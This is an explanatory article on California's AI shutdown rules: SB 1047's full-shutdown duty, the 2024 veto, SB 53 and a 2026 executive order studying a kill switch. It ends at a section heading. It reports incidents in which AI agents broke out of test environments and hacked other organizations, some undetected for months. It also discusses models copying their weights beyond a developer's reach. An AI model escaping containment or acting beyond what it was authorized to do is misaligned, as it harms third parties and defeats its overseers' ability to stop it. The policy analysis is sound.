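# Newsom's 2026 AI kill-switch order and the shutdown provisions of SB 1047

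## The three California measures and the terms they use

Between 2024 and 2026, California's government twice considered requiring companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models to be able to switch them off. In August 2024 the Legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which would have required this, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. In 2025 the state enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a law about safety plans and incident reports that does not include a shutdown requirement. In September 2026 Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, directing state agencies to study a mandatory "kill switch", the popular name for a means of turning off one of these models in an emergency.

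Two years after refusing to sign a shutdown requirement, Newsom was asking how to write one. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, an article for the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters, called this a "change of tune". That is a fair description of the politics, but the two acts are less opposed legally, because the order did not create a shutdown requirement to replace the one he had vetoed.

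### From the 2024 bill to the 2026 report

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047. The Assembly passed the final text on 28 August 2024 and the Senate on 29 August. Most of the bill concerned safety plans, audits and liability for catastrophes. Its shutdown provision would have made companies keep a way of switching off any model under their direct control in case something went wrong, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). On 29 September 2024 Newsom returned the bill to the Senate "without my signature", as he wrote in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024).

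Exactly a year later, on 29 September 2025, he signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It drew on a report by academics whom Newsom had asked to study the regulation of advanced AI. The Governor of California's press release, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presented the law as a balance between safety and a thriving industry. The law's main tools are published safety frameworks, reports of serious incidents to the state and protection for whistleblowers.

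Kuang reported a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments, reached the open internet and attacked other organizations' computers. Newsom signed Order N-9-26 on 18 September 2026. It gave the Government Operations Agency (GovOps) until 16 November to deliver recommendations, in consultation with the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) and national experts. The state released the resulting report on 18 November.

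The report went further than the order had asked. According to the accompanying press release from the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), developers would need verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state would gain the authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The headline of the September order mentioned only the ability to switch a model off, which is separate from the power to require someone to do so.

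None of this is law yet. Legislators can propose new bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December 2026, according to a CalMatters article that the local news site Lost Coast Outpost republished as *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law", and he may well be the governor who signs any such law, rather than Newsom.

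### What a bill, a statute and an executive order can compel

A bill passed by both houses goes to the governor and has no legal force until it becomes law. If the governor vetoes it, the Legislature has 60 calendar days, excluding days of joint recess, to override the veto, according to a rule cited in the California State Assembly's (2024) daily file for the week of the SB 1047 veto. The Legislature did not override that veto, so no company had to build the shutdown capability SB 1047 described, and no court interpreted its provisions. The finished text is still useful for comparison and for drafting similar laws, but there is no record of how it would have worked.

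Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 became law. The Secretary of State entered it as Chapter 138 of the Statutes of 2025 on the day Newsom signed it, according to the bill-tracking service LegiScan's page *CA SB53* (2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It binds private companies directly. A developer that breaks it faces a civil penalty, which the state's Attorney General enforces, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The ordinary way to add a shutdown duty to SB 53 is to pass another bill.

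In an executive order, the governor, as head of the executive branch, tells state agencies what to do. SCOCAblog's *The Governor's Powers* explains that the California constitution gives the power to make laws to the Legislature, and that executive officers cannot use that power without some constitutional justification. Agencies can write regulations that bind companies, but only where the Legislature has authorized them to, according to the National Law Review's *What Authority Exactly Does The Governor Have Under The Emergency Services Act?*.

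The one large exception is the California Emergency Services Act, under which the governor's orders and regulations "have the force and effect of law", according to the text in Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023). Newsom did not use that power in September 2026. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* declares no emergency, and its three numbered commands are all addressed to GovOps. The kill switch appears in the third, on a list of possible amendments to state law that the agency had to assess for feasibility and likely effect. The order therefore treats a shutdown duty as something the Legislature would have to enact, and it could not itself have imposed that duty on OpenAI or anyone else.

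The publicity for the order went further than its text. The Governor of California's press release, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026), had a headline about advancing "the creation of an AI kill switch", but further down it listed an "emergency shutoff" among proposals under consideration. CBS News correctly reported in *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) that the order "does not require a shutoff yet". The November report has even less legal force than the order because it is only advice.

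### Weights, training and the 10^26 threshold

For the purposes of a shutdown, an AI model is mostly a very large collection of numbers called model weights. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that "helps determine how inputs are transformed into outputs". SB 53 keeps that definition almost word for word.

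Training is the process that sets the weights. A computer runs examples through the model, compares the results with the desired ones, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a huge number of times. Developers often then fine-tune the model, which means adjusting the trained weights with additional data, for instance to make it better at programming or more likely to refuse dangerous requests.

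Both bills decide which models to regulate by the amount of arithmetic used to train them. The threshold is more than 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros, where an operation is one elementary step such as multiplying two numbers. Both texts specify "integer or floating-point" operations, which means the numbers may be whole or have a fractional part. A machine doing a trillion operations a second would take about three million years to reach the threshold. The computing clusters that SB 1047 would have regulated are much faster. The bill defines them as sets of linked machines with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second. At 10^20 operations a second, a cluster would reach the threshold in 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. A real training run on such a cluster would take longer, since machines do not work at their theoretical maximum throughout.

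SB 1047 regulated "covered models", and for a newly trained model to count as one, its computation also had to cost more than $100 million at market prices. SB 53 regulates "frontier models" and has no cost test. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, defines a frontier model as a foundation model above the 10^26 line, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks, so a program that only reads X-rays would not qualify, however much computation went into it.

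SB 53 assigns its heaviest duties by company size rather than by what a company's models can do. These duties fall on a "large frontier developer", a company that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year.

A count of operations is a crude measure of danger because it doesn't show whether a model can help someone make a weapon or break into a bank. It is useful because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. SB 53 reflects this concern for predictability by requiring the state's Department of Technology, when it recommends changes to the definitions, to consider how far a developer could know in advance whether the law will apply.

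### What it means to run a model, and to stop one

A set of weights on a disk does nothing. For the public to use a model, roughly this has to happen:

1. The developer stores the finished weights as files, on its own equipment or on equipment it rents.
2. Somebody copies those files onto servers with specialized chips, usually in a data center. A popular model runs as many identical copies at once, often in several places.
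3. A user types a request into an app, or another company's software sends one over the internet. A server puts the request through the arithmetic that the weights define and produces a reply.
4. The reply goes back to the user, and the server takes the next request. The weights normally stay as they were.

"Shutting down" could mean stopping any of several activities in this chain, and stopping each has a different result. A phrase in SB 1047's rules for safety protocols happens to list them: to "train, operate, possess, and provide external access" to a model.

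A developer can halt a training run, which prevents a new model from being finished but leaves older ones working. It can close outside access, which cuts off customers but lets the company's own staff keep using the model. (SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send Cal OES regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.) It can stop the servers, which ends all use on those machines, but the weights stay on disk and someone can load them again later. Or it can delete the weights, which is the only one of these steps that is hard to undo, and only if no other copy exists.

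A developer that rents its servers shares physical control over a shutdown with the company that operates them. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 1047 describes a requirement that operators of computer clusters be able to shut down any resources being used to train an advanced model.

The effect of a shutdown depends mainly on who holds the model's weights. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights and provides access over the internet. Ordinary users of hosted models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude send and receive text but never have the model itself, so they lose access immediately if the company stops serving it.

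The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's files. Anyone can download them and, with enough hardware, run, copy or alter the model without permission. The developer can take down its own download page and servers, but it cannot shut down other people's copies. SB 53's definition of "deploy" covers both hosted and open-weight models, because it includes making a frontier model available to others for use, modification or copying. Someone who steals a hosted model's weights can use it much like an open-weight model, which is one reason SB 1047 would have required developers to report the theft or "escape" of model weights as a safety incident.

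### Agents and loss of control

An AI agent is a system that uses a model to pursue a task over many steps, rather than just answering and then waiting. Software around the model lets it search the web, write and run programs or operate other services, then feeds the results back so that the model can choose the next step. Nobody has to approve each step. An agent told to find security flaws in a test network might take thousands of actions before a person looks at the outcome, and if it gets out of the test network, some of those actions may affect computers that belong to someone else.

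Loss of control usually means that an AI system acts outside what its developer or user authorized and can limit. SB 53 uses the term without defining it. The law counts loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, which the developer must report, only if it causes death or bodily injury. The catastrophic risks it addresses include a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The earlier SB 1047 described the same idea in terms of the model's behavior, with a category for a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user".

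The term covers cases of very different severity. Suppose an agent leaves its test environment and breaks into another company's website while its model still runs on the developer's servers. The developer has lost control of the agent's actions but can end them by stopping those servers. If the agent had first copied the model's weights to machines elsewhere, stopping the developer's servers would leave that copy running. Even in the first case, somebody has to notice the problem, and the preamble to the Governor of California's order describes agents that worked to hack other companies "in some instances undetected for months".

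## What SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut down

SB 1047 would have required a developer to be able to promptly stop training a covered model and turn off every copy and modified version of it under the developer's control. The developer would normally have decided when to do this. No state official could have ordered a shutdown without going to court. In August 2024, about six weeks before the veto, the Legislature removed the lines that listed a shutdown among the orders a court could issue.

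### Which models the bill covered

Under the California Legislature's final text, a model could qualify as a covered model in two ways before 2027. A newly trained model counted if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that computation cost more than $100 million. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model counted if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The developer had to make a reasonable estimate of the cost, using average cloud-computing prices at the start of training or fine-tuning.

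From 2027, GovOps could have changed the operation thresholds by regulation, with the approval of a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models, but the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation. Since a model had to exceed both thresholds to be covered, the cost threshold would have mattered more as computing got cheaper. In 2024 the two roughly coincided, because 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, according to the law firm Foley (2024). If prices had then halved, a developer could have used up to 2 × 10^26 operations without being covered. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis for a June hearing, acknowledged that the Legislature might have to revise the cost figure later.

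No model that existed in mid-2024 was large enough to be covered. Foley estimated that Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest training run at the time, used 5 × 10^25 operations, and expected models to pass the threshold within a year. The committee put the most advanced models further below the threshold, at about a tenth of it.

The bill also applied to "covered model derivatives". These included exact copies of a covered model, copies combined with other software, and copies modified without fine-tuning, for example by giving the model access to new tools. Copies with a modest amount of fine-tuning were supposed to count too, but the final text included them only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, that leaves out nearly all ordinary fine-tuning, which costs far less.

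This looks like a drafting slip. The June version had no minimum cost in that line. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explains that the bill's backers added a $10 million threshold in August so that people who did small fine-tuning jobs would not count as developers. The same phrase seems to have ended up in the definition of a derivative, where it had a quite different effect. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide to the August text, describes a derivative as a copy or modified version of a covered model, which is probably what the drafters meant. A court might have agreed, but a developer's lawyer would have had a decent argument against that reading.

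### The definition of a full shutdown

A "full shutdown" in the final bill had three parts, and a developer had to be able to carry out all of them.

The first requirement was that developers be able to stop training a covered model partway through a run.

The developer also had to be able to stop the covered model itself from operating, wherever the developer controlled it. Closing public access would not have been enough, because the company's own researchers could still have been running the model.

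The last part extended the same requirement to every derivative the developer controlled. If a company ran a general chatbot, a programming assistant and an internal research tool, all based on one covered model, it would have had to be able to stop all three.

The definition did not include deleting the weights. Earlier drafts treated deletion as a separate, harsher remedy, which supports reading "shutdown" as reversible.

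The bill narrowed the duty most by limiting it to copies the developer controls, but it never defined "control". A developer clearly controls a model on its own servers and clearly doesn't control a copy that a stranger downloaded. The case is harder if the developer licenses its weights to a cloud company, which then runs the model for its own customers. Courts would have had to decide whether the developer controls that copy, which might depend on the contract or on whether the developer has any technical means of stopping it.

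The bill did not define "promptly" either, so it set no specific time limit. It also left the method to the developer, as the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* points out. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expected developers to build the capability into the hardware that trained or ran a model, rather than into the model itself, so the "switch" could have been a reliable procedure for stopping the right servers.

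### What developers had to do, and when

A developer had to have the shutdown capability in place before it began the initial training of a covered model. This timing follows from the definition of a shutdown, which included stopping training. The duty therefore applied before anyone knew what the model could do.

As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) let a developer avoid the shutdown duty by determining that its model had no hazardous capabilities and would not come close to having any. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that developers would have to make this judgment before training, when there was nothing to test. The committee agreed and removed the exemption. This made the bill simpler but stricter on this point, because every covered model, even a harmless one, now needed a shutdown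 capability.

Before training, the developer also had to write a safety and security protocol setting out how it would manage the model's risks. The protocol had to describe "in detail the conditions under which a developer would enact a full shutdown", but the bill did not list any such conditions. One company might have promised to shut down at the first sign that a model was copying its own weights elsewhere, and another only after confirmed harm to outsiders.

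The developer would still have had to implement the protocol as written, put senior staff in charge of compliance and review it every year. If one of the protocol's conditions for shutting down had been met and the developer had ignored it, the Attorney General could have argued that the developer was breaking the law. This gave careful companies some reason to write vague conditions, but another clause required enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed the protocol. The developer also had to publish the protocol. It could redact trade secrets and information that might endanger the public, but the Attorney General could demand the full version.

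Turning a model off can do damage if a hospital network or an electricity company relies on it. The bill therefore required developers carrying out a full shutdown to consider, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, which it defined as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on the state's security, economic security, public health or safety. Neither the February text nor the draft of 5 June contained this clause. The clause did not specify how much disruption would justify leaving a dangerous model on. Its reference to "particular covered model derivatives" suggests that the drafters expected developers to consider different versions of a model separately.

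The main duties did not apply to a product or service where they strictly conflicted with a developer's contract with the federal government. A developer could not have used that exception for the same model's commercial customers.

### The parallel duty on computing clusters

The bill placed a similar duty on companies that operate large computing clusters. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to have written policies for checking the customer's identity, assessing whether the customer intended to train such a model, and keeping records. The operator also had to be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using "to train or operate models under the customer's control".

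This wording is broader than the developer's duty in one respect, because it refers to "models" and not only to covered models. It could also have applied to some open-weight copies that the original developer could not shut down. If a large company had run a downloaded open-weight model on a big enough rented cluster, the original developer would have had no duty to stop that copy, but the cluster's operator would have needed to be able to turn off the machines.

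The Legislature changed this clause several times. In February the clause required a shutdown capability "in the event of an emergency". By the June committee hearing it covered resources used to train a covered model, and by July it covered operation as well as training, according to Foley's summary. The Legislature had also removed the reference to an emergency without replacing it. The final bill therefore required cluster operators to have the capability but gave no guidance on when to use it or on what should happen if the operator and the customer disagreed.

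### Who could order a shutdown

Under the final bill, the developer ordinarily decided when to shut down a model, based on the conditions in its own protocol. The Attorney General could not just tell a company to shut one down, but had to sue for a violation of the law and ask a court for an order.

The February version of SB 1047 let a judge award "an order for the full shutdown of a covered model" and separately order the deletion of a model and its weights. The California Legislature's draft of 5 June kept the shutdown order, and Foley found modification, full shutdown and deletion among the remedies available in the 3 July text. The August amendments removed the explicit references to these remedies.

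| Stage in 2024 | What a full shutdown covered | What the text allowed a court to order |
|---|---|---|
| February, as introduced | All copies and derivatives on machines in a person's custody, control or possession | Full shutdown or deletion, both named |
| 5 June | Copies held by the original developer or a cluster operator, with an exception for standard licenses | Full shutdown or deletion, both named |
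| Committee amendments of June, and the July text | Training, the model, and derivatives the developer controls | Modification, full shutdown or deletion, all named |
| Final text, after the August amendments | Training, plus the model and derivatives where the developer controls them | An injunction or other appropriate relief, with neither shutdown nor deletion named |

A court could still have ordered a shutdown under the final bill, which allowed "injunctive or declaratory relief" and "any other relief that the court deems appropriate". An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, which could include an order to stop running a model. Calvin described the change as a simplification that brought the bill closer to existing California law, under which a judge grants an injunction only against a wrongful act that threatens irreparable injury. Calvin said the bar would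 be high, "but reachable when truly necessary".

The August changes may have made early intervention easier in one way. The February text allowed injunctions and deletion orders only in response to harm or an imminent risk to public safety. The final text attached a similar condition to fines but left injunctions to the general law. The *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, explained that a court could act before a critical harm occurred, for example by ordering a developer to reduce an unreasonable risk before continuing to distribute the model commercially.

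SB 1047 aimed to prevent what it called "critical harms." These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on the same scale caused by a model acting with little human supervision, if a person who did the same thing would be committing a serious enough crime, and other harms of comparable severity.

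The Attorney General's best legal basis for a shutdown order was probably a ban separate from the shutdown duty. It prohibited a developer from using a covered model, or making it available, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. If a company kept a dangerous model running for its customers, the Attorney General could have asked a judge to enforce the ban. But the ban did not apply to use exclusively for training or reasonable evaluation, which would have complicated a case like those of 2026, when AI systems broke out of test environments. The Attorney General might have had to rely instead on the developer's broader duty to take reasonable care, or on its failure to follow its own protocol.

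The early drafts would also have created a Frontier Model Division in the state government to issue guidance on which kinds of AI events were likely to amount to a state of emergency and what the governor could order in response. An advisory committee would have helped the governor decide when to proclaim one. The August amendments removed the division and its emergency guidance from the bill after critics complained of too much bureaucracy. The emergency shutdown authority that GovOps recommended in 2026 has more in common with these deleted provisions than with anything in the bill that Newsom vetoed.

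### Penalties, audits and incident reports

The maximum fine for a developer's first violation was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30 percent for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum fines would be $10 million and $30 million. A court could impose them only for violations from 2026 onward that caused death, bodily harm, theft or property damage, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety.

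A developer that had never built a shutdown capability would therefore not have faced a fine unless harm had occurred or danger was imminent. The Attorney General could still have sought an injunction requiring the company to build one. Fines for cluster operators would not have depended on harm and would have been much smaller, at up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, capped at $10 million for related violations.

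The bill also required each developer, from 2026, to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance and to publish a redacted copy of the audit report. An auditor would presumably have checked whether the shutdown capability existed. But the bill did not explicitly require developers to rehearse a shutdown, and it's hard to know whether an untested procedure would work. GovOps was due to write binding rules for the audits and could perhaps have used them to require rehearsals.

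The developer had to report a safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it or having good reason to believe it had occurred. An event counted as an incident only if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Three days is reasonable for an investigation but slow for an emergency, and the bill relied on the company to act in the meantime.

### The dispute over open-weight models

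The shutdown clause was one of the biggest worries in the bill for people who publish and use open-weight models. If the law required a developer to be able to shut down every copy of a model, including copies other people had downloaded, the only safe course would be never to publish the weights.

The February text gave them some grounds for concern. It defined a full shutdown as ending the operation of a model, "including all copies and derivative models", on every machine within the custody, control or possession of "a person". The bill used "person" to mean almost any individual or private organization. In context, the clause probably referred to the machines of whoever was carrying out the shutdown. But the text didn't make that clear, and a company deciding whether to release a very expensive model would not want to depend on that interpretation.

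In June the Legislature added an exception for models received under a license that was neither granted at the licensor's discretion nor separately negotiated. Open-weight licenses often work this way, since anyone who accepts the standard terms can download the model. *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* (2024), an article on the policy site MultiState.ai, describes the exception as a response to advocates who feared that only closed models could comply.

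The California Chamber of Commerce called the exception "unnecessarily difficult to interpret" and "altogether insufficient" in comments that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced. It argued that requiring developers to build shutdown capabilities "into their models" would discourage open release, as would the risk of liability for what other people later did with those models. The chamber said liability should fall on the user who intended the harm. Meta, which had published the weights of its own large models, also opposed the bill. In a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, told lawmakers that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses".

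The committee rewrote the definition to deal with the first complaint. It dropped the license exception and limited the duty to derivatives that the developer controlled. The committee wrote in its analysis that the open-source community could "rest easy" because downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch". Senator Wiener also maintained that the duty covered only copies the developer controlled. The final text supports his reading, and it is more explicit than the June version because it applies the limit to the covered model as well as to its derivatives. The Legislature did not change that definition between the 22 August version and the bill's passage.

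The amendments therefore met the objection as far as shutdown was concerned. A developer that published its weights would have had to be able to stop its own training runs and servers. It would not have had to build a remote switch into the released files or track down copies online, and a court could hardly have faulted it for failing to stop machines it did not control.

The complaint about liability was harder to answer, because other duties in the bill extended to copies outside the developer's control. Before releasing a model, the developer had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place so that neither the model nor its derivatives would cause a critical harm. The ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk also covered its derivatives. The drafters limited the shutdown, cybersecurity and incident-reporting duties to derivatives "controlled by the developer", but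 they left those words out of these two provisions.

For a company thinking about publishing its weights, this could have mattered more than the shutdown clause. Before release, it would have had to consider whether someone might remove the model's safeguards and use it to attack, say, a power grid. The risk would have been harder to justify because nobody could recall the model afterwards. So the bill did not require a kill switch for open-weight models, but the lack of one would still have counted against releasing the most dangerous of them. Supporters could reasonably regard this as the purpose of the bill, but it was still a burden on open release, and the committee's assurance about kill switches did not address it.

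The original developer would remain responsible for a model even if someone fine-tuned it with up to almost a third of the computing power of a 10^26-operation training run. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee safety across that whole range, writing, "It is not clear that this is possible." A model's behavior can change after very little fine-tuning. The committee's analysis cited guidance from OpenAI that changes start to appear after 50 to 100 examples, which the analysis estimated at about 200,000 tokens, or small pieces of text. Leaked and possibly unreliable figures put the original training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many.

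Later amendments reduced this burden and made developers' liability more predictable, but did not remove that liability. In August "reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance" as the standard, so a developer had to act as a sensible company would rather than give assurances about every outcome. The bill also excluded harms that the developer's work had not caused or materially enabled. Calvin explained that the original developer would not be responsible if an attacker could just as easily have built the dangerous model from scratch. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model heavily enough to pass both thresholds became the developer of a new covered model and took on the duties that came with it.

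Businesses that built products on someone else's model also worried that a shutdown could take that model away. The final text removed most of this risk for businesses using downloaded weights, because the developer had no duty to shut down their copies. Businesses using a hosted model were still exposed, since a full shutdown would have stopped the service and any customized versions running on the developer's servers. But the developer could already withdraw a hosted model for commercial reasons, with or without the bill. The bill mainly added a requirement that the developer be able to stop everything quickly.

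Anthropic viewed the bill more favorably after it was amended. Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, a detailed commentary on the near-final text, credited the company with many of the last amendments and thought they involved a few big compromises that somewhat weakened the bill's protections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Newsom that the amended bill was "substantially improved" and that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, according to techyes' *California sb 1047 ai safety bill passed state assembly governor newsom signature*. His cautious judgment concerned the whole bill, not the shutdown clause in particular, but it shows that at least one company likely to be covered thought it could accept the shutdown duty.

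## Why Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024

Newsom wrote in his veto message that SB 1047 selected models by the wrong measure, ignored how people would use them and lacked a proper analysis of where AI was heading. The message contained no objection to the bill's shutdown duty and no mention of a shutdown or kill switch. A California governor has to accept or reject a bill of this kind as a whole, so the veto blocked the shutdown duty too.

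### The objections to a kill switch that Newsom did not use

Opponents had objected specifically to the shutdown clause, some of them directly to Newsom. On 6 September, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and other business groups asked him to veto the bill, listing "kill switches and full shutdown mandates" among its faults. They gave little argument for this objection. They discussed the kill switch in the same paragraph as the identity checks on cloud customers, and warned that such rules would violate customers' privacy and drive them away from American cloud companies. Those are reasonable concerns about identity checks, but they have little to do with the ability to shut down a model.

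Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI developers, had made a fuller case to Senator Wiener on 2 August:

- The shutdown duty applied to every covered model, "whether in the control of the developer or not". This was a fair reading of the July text, but the Legislature fixed the wording later in August.
- Developers would have to build a switch into all their models, because they could not know before training which ones the bill would cover. This is weaker, since a developer can estimate computation and cost in advance.
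- Hackers could exploit a kill switch, much as they can exploit a backdoor in encryption. That depends on the design. A remote control hidden inside the model would be a tempting target, but a developer that stops its own servers is using controls it already has.

Other critics worried about the effect on people who build on someone else's model. Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) argued in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill* that programmers would be slower to write code and collaborate if the programs they downloaded might be deleted. Representative Zoe Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the House science committee, told Wiener that no entrepreneur would build a product on a system whose developer "could pull the plug at any time".

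Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, answered that the shutdown duty covered only models in the developer's possession and ended once the developer released the weights. That dealt with Li's complaint about downloads. It was a weaker answer to Lofgren's concern about an entrepreneur, who might well be renting access to a hosted model. But the entrepreneur already risked losing that access without the bill.

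The clause also had defenders, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. He welcomed it in *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (Bengio, 2024), an opinion article that Wiener's office had helped to place. He pointed out that the clause covered only models under the developer's control so that open-source developers could comply.

The letter that Anthropic (2024) sent Newsom on 21 August is probably the best evidence of how a regulated company saw the shutdown duty. Anthropic listed the parts of the bill that still bothered it, including the audits, the checks on cloud customers, the short deadlines for reporting incidents and the whistleblower rules, but it did not list shutdown. It expected the bill as a whole to be a "feasible compliance burden". However, it objected to the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions before any harm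 had occurred, which was the state's only way to force a shutdown.

Nothing Newsom wrote in 2024 conflicts with supporting a kill switch later, but his silence on the shutdown clause doesn't mean he approved of it. He may have disliked the clause and thought his broader objections were enough.

### A threshold based on size and cost

Newsom's most developed argument was about which models the bill covered. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive ones risked creating "a false sense of security" about the state's control of AI. He thought smaller, specialized models might be "equally or even more dangerous". For example, a small model trained on biological data could conceivably be more useful for designing a pathogen than a large general chatbot.

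The California Chamber of Commerce had made nearly the same point three weeks earlier, when it called the bill "overly broad and too narrow" for equating size with risk. Li had also called the threshold arbitrary. The criticism was common by then, so the resemblance does not show that Newsom took it from the lobbyists.

Wiener had defended the threshold in his letter to Lofgren, saying it spared startups and focused on the systems with "the greatest potential for both benefit and harm". After the veto, he complained in a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that Newsom was faulting the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far.

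Newsom's criticism that small models can be just as dangerous has some force, because regulators could not have lowered the bill's cost threshold. If a model that cost less to train had proved dangerous, they would have needed a new law to cover it. The obvious remedy is to regulate some small models as well, but Newsom did not propose this, and it would have burdened the startups and academics whom the bill's opponents said they were protecting.

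The threshold determines who has to have a shutdown switch, which is a separate question from whether a switch is worth having. The worry about false security still applies to some extent, since people might relax on hearing that the biggest models have an off switch, and a smaller model without one might then do the damage. But the lack of a switch on small models is a poor reason to leave large ones without one. The objection is a reason to define the covered models better, and perhaps to claim less about what the law achieves.

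### How and where people use a model

Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether people were using an AI system in a risky setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wrote that it would have applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" as long as a large system performed them. On this view, the law should treat a tool that helps doctors choose a treatment more strictly than one that drafts party invitations, even if both run on the same model.

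Supporters thought this misdescribed the bill. The duties would have fallen mainly on the company that trained the model, and a business using the model to sort its email would have had none. Most of the standards also weren't especially strict. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, a line-by-line reply to the veto message, summed up most of the required safeguards as having a policy, telling the state what it was, and following it.

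Wiener had already faced a version of this complaint in August, when Lofgren criticized the bill for neglecting "demonstrable AI risks" such as misinformation and discrimination. He replied that California's Legislature usually handles such problems in separate bills, and he listed nine other AI bills then before it. Newsom later signed five of the nine, mostly on deepfakes and the labeling of AI content. The five did not include AB 2930, the bill closest to Newsom's complaint, which would have required impact assessments for tools that make automated decisions.

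This objection doesn't apply well to a shutdown duty. A model that helps someone attack a power grid may be running in an ordinary chat window, and an agent can break out of a company's own test environment before anyone deploys it. In either case, the developer needs to be able to stop the model, whatever its intended use. The setting matters much more in deciding whether to use the switch, and SB 1047 addressed that, though vaguely, in its clause on critical infrastructure.

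### The evidence behind the bill

Newsom's last main objection was that Californians should not have to accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He seems to have meant a study of how fast AI was improving and what it would soon be able to do. He didn't say which provisions lacked support.

Lofgren had been more specific, writing that no standardized tests yet existed for developers to confirm that a model could cause a "critical harm", and that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models leading to mass casualties or weapons. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) also called the bill's requirements "premature" in asking Newsom for a veto.

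In reply, Wiener cited Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who expected AI models to be able to create novel pathogens before long, and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both named weapons capabilities as a potential threat from their models. He also argued that a Legislature that waited for completely clear standards would never legislate. Four senior academics, including the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, had told Newsom that the bill was the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) stressed in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* that the bill created no licensing regime. After the veto, Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", since leading AI researchers had helped to craft it.

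Most of what Wiener cited was expert forecasting, and there was almost no record of actual catastrophic harm, so "patently absurd" goes too far. Even Anthropic, which took the risks seriously, placed serious misuse in the future, "perhaps in as little as 1-3 years" away. Newsom could reasonably say that the evidence was thin, though the forecasts came from people with good reason to know.

Thin evidence is a stronger objection to some duties than to others. Reliable tests matter a great deal if a law makes a company liable for failing to foresee a catastrophe. But a company can prepare to stop a model without knowing what will go wrong, and that preparation is most useful when forecasts are wrong. Evidence would still help with the difficult parts of a shutdown rule, such as deciding when to use the switch and checking that the procedure works in practice, and it would help show whether the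 danger justifies the cost. New events could weaken the objection about thin evidence more easily than Newsom's other objections.

Newsom also called for adaptable regulation, writing that any framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". Anthropic agreed, arguing for "very adaptable regulation", but thought the bill's safety protocols were flexible because developers would write their own. The shutdown clause was also flexible, since it did not specify a method.

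### What Newsom conceded

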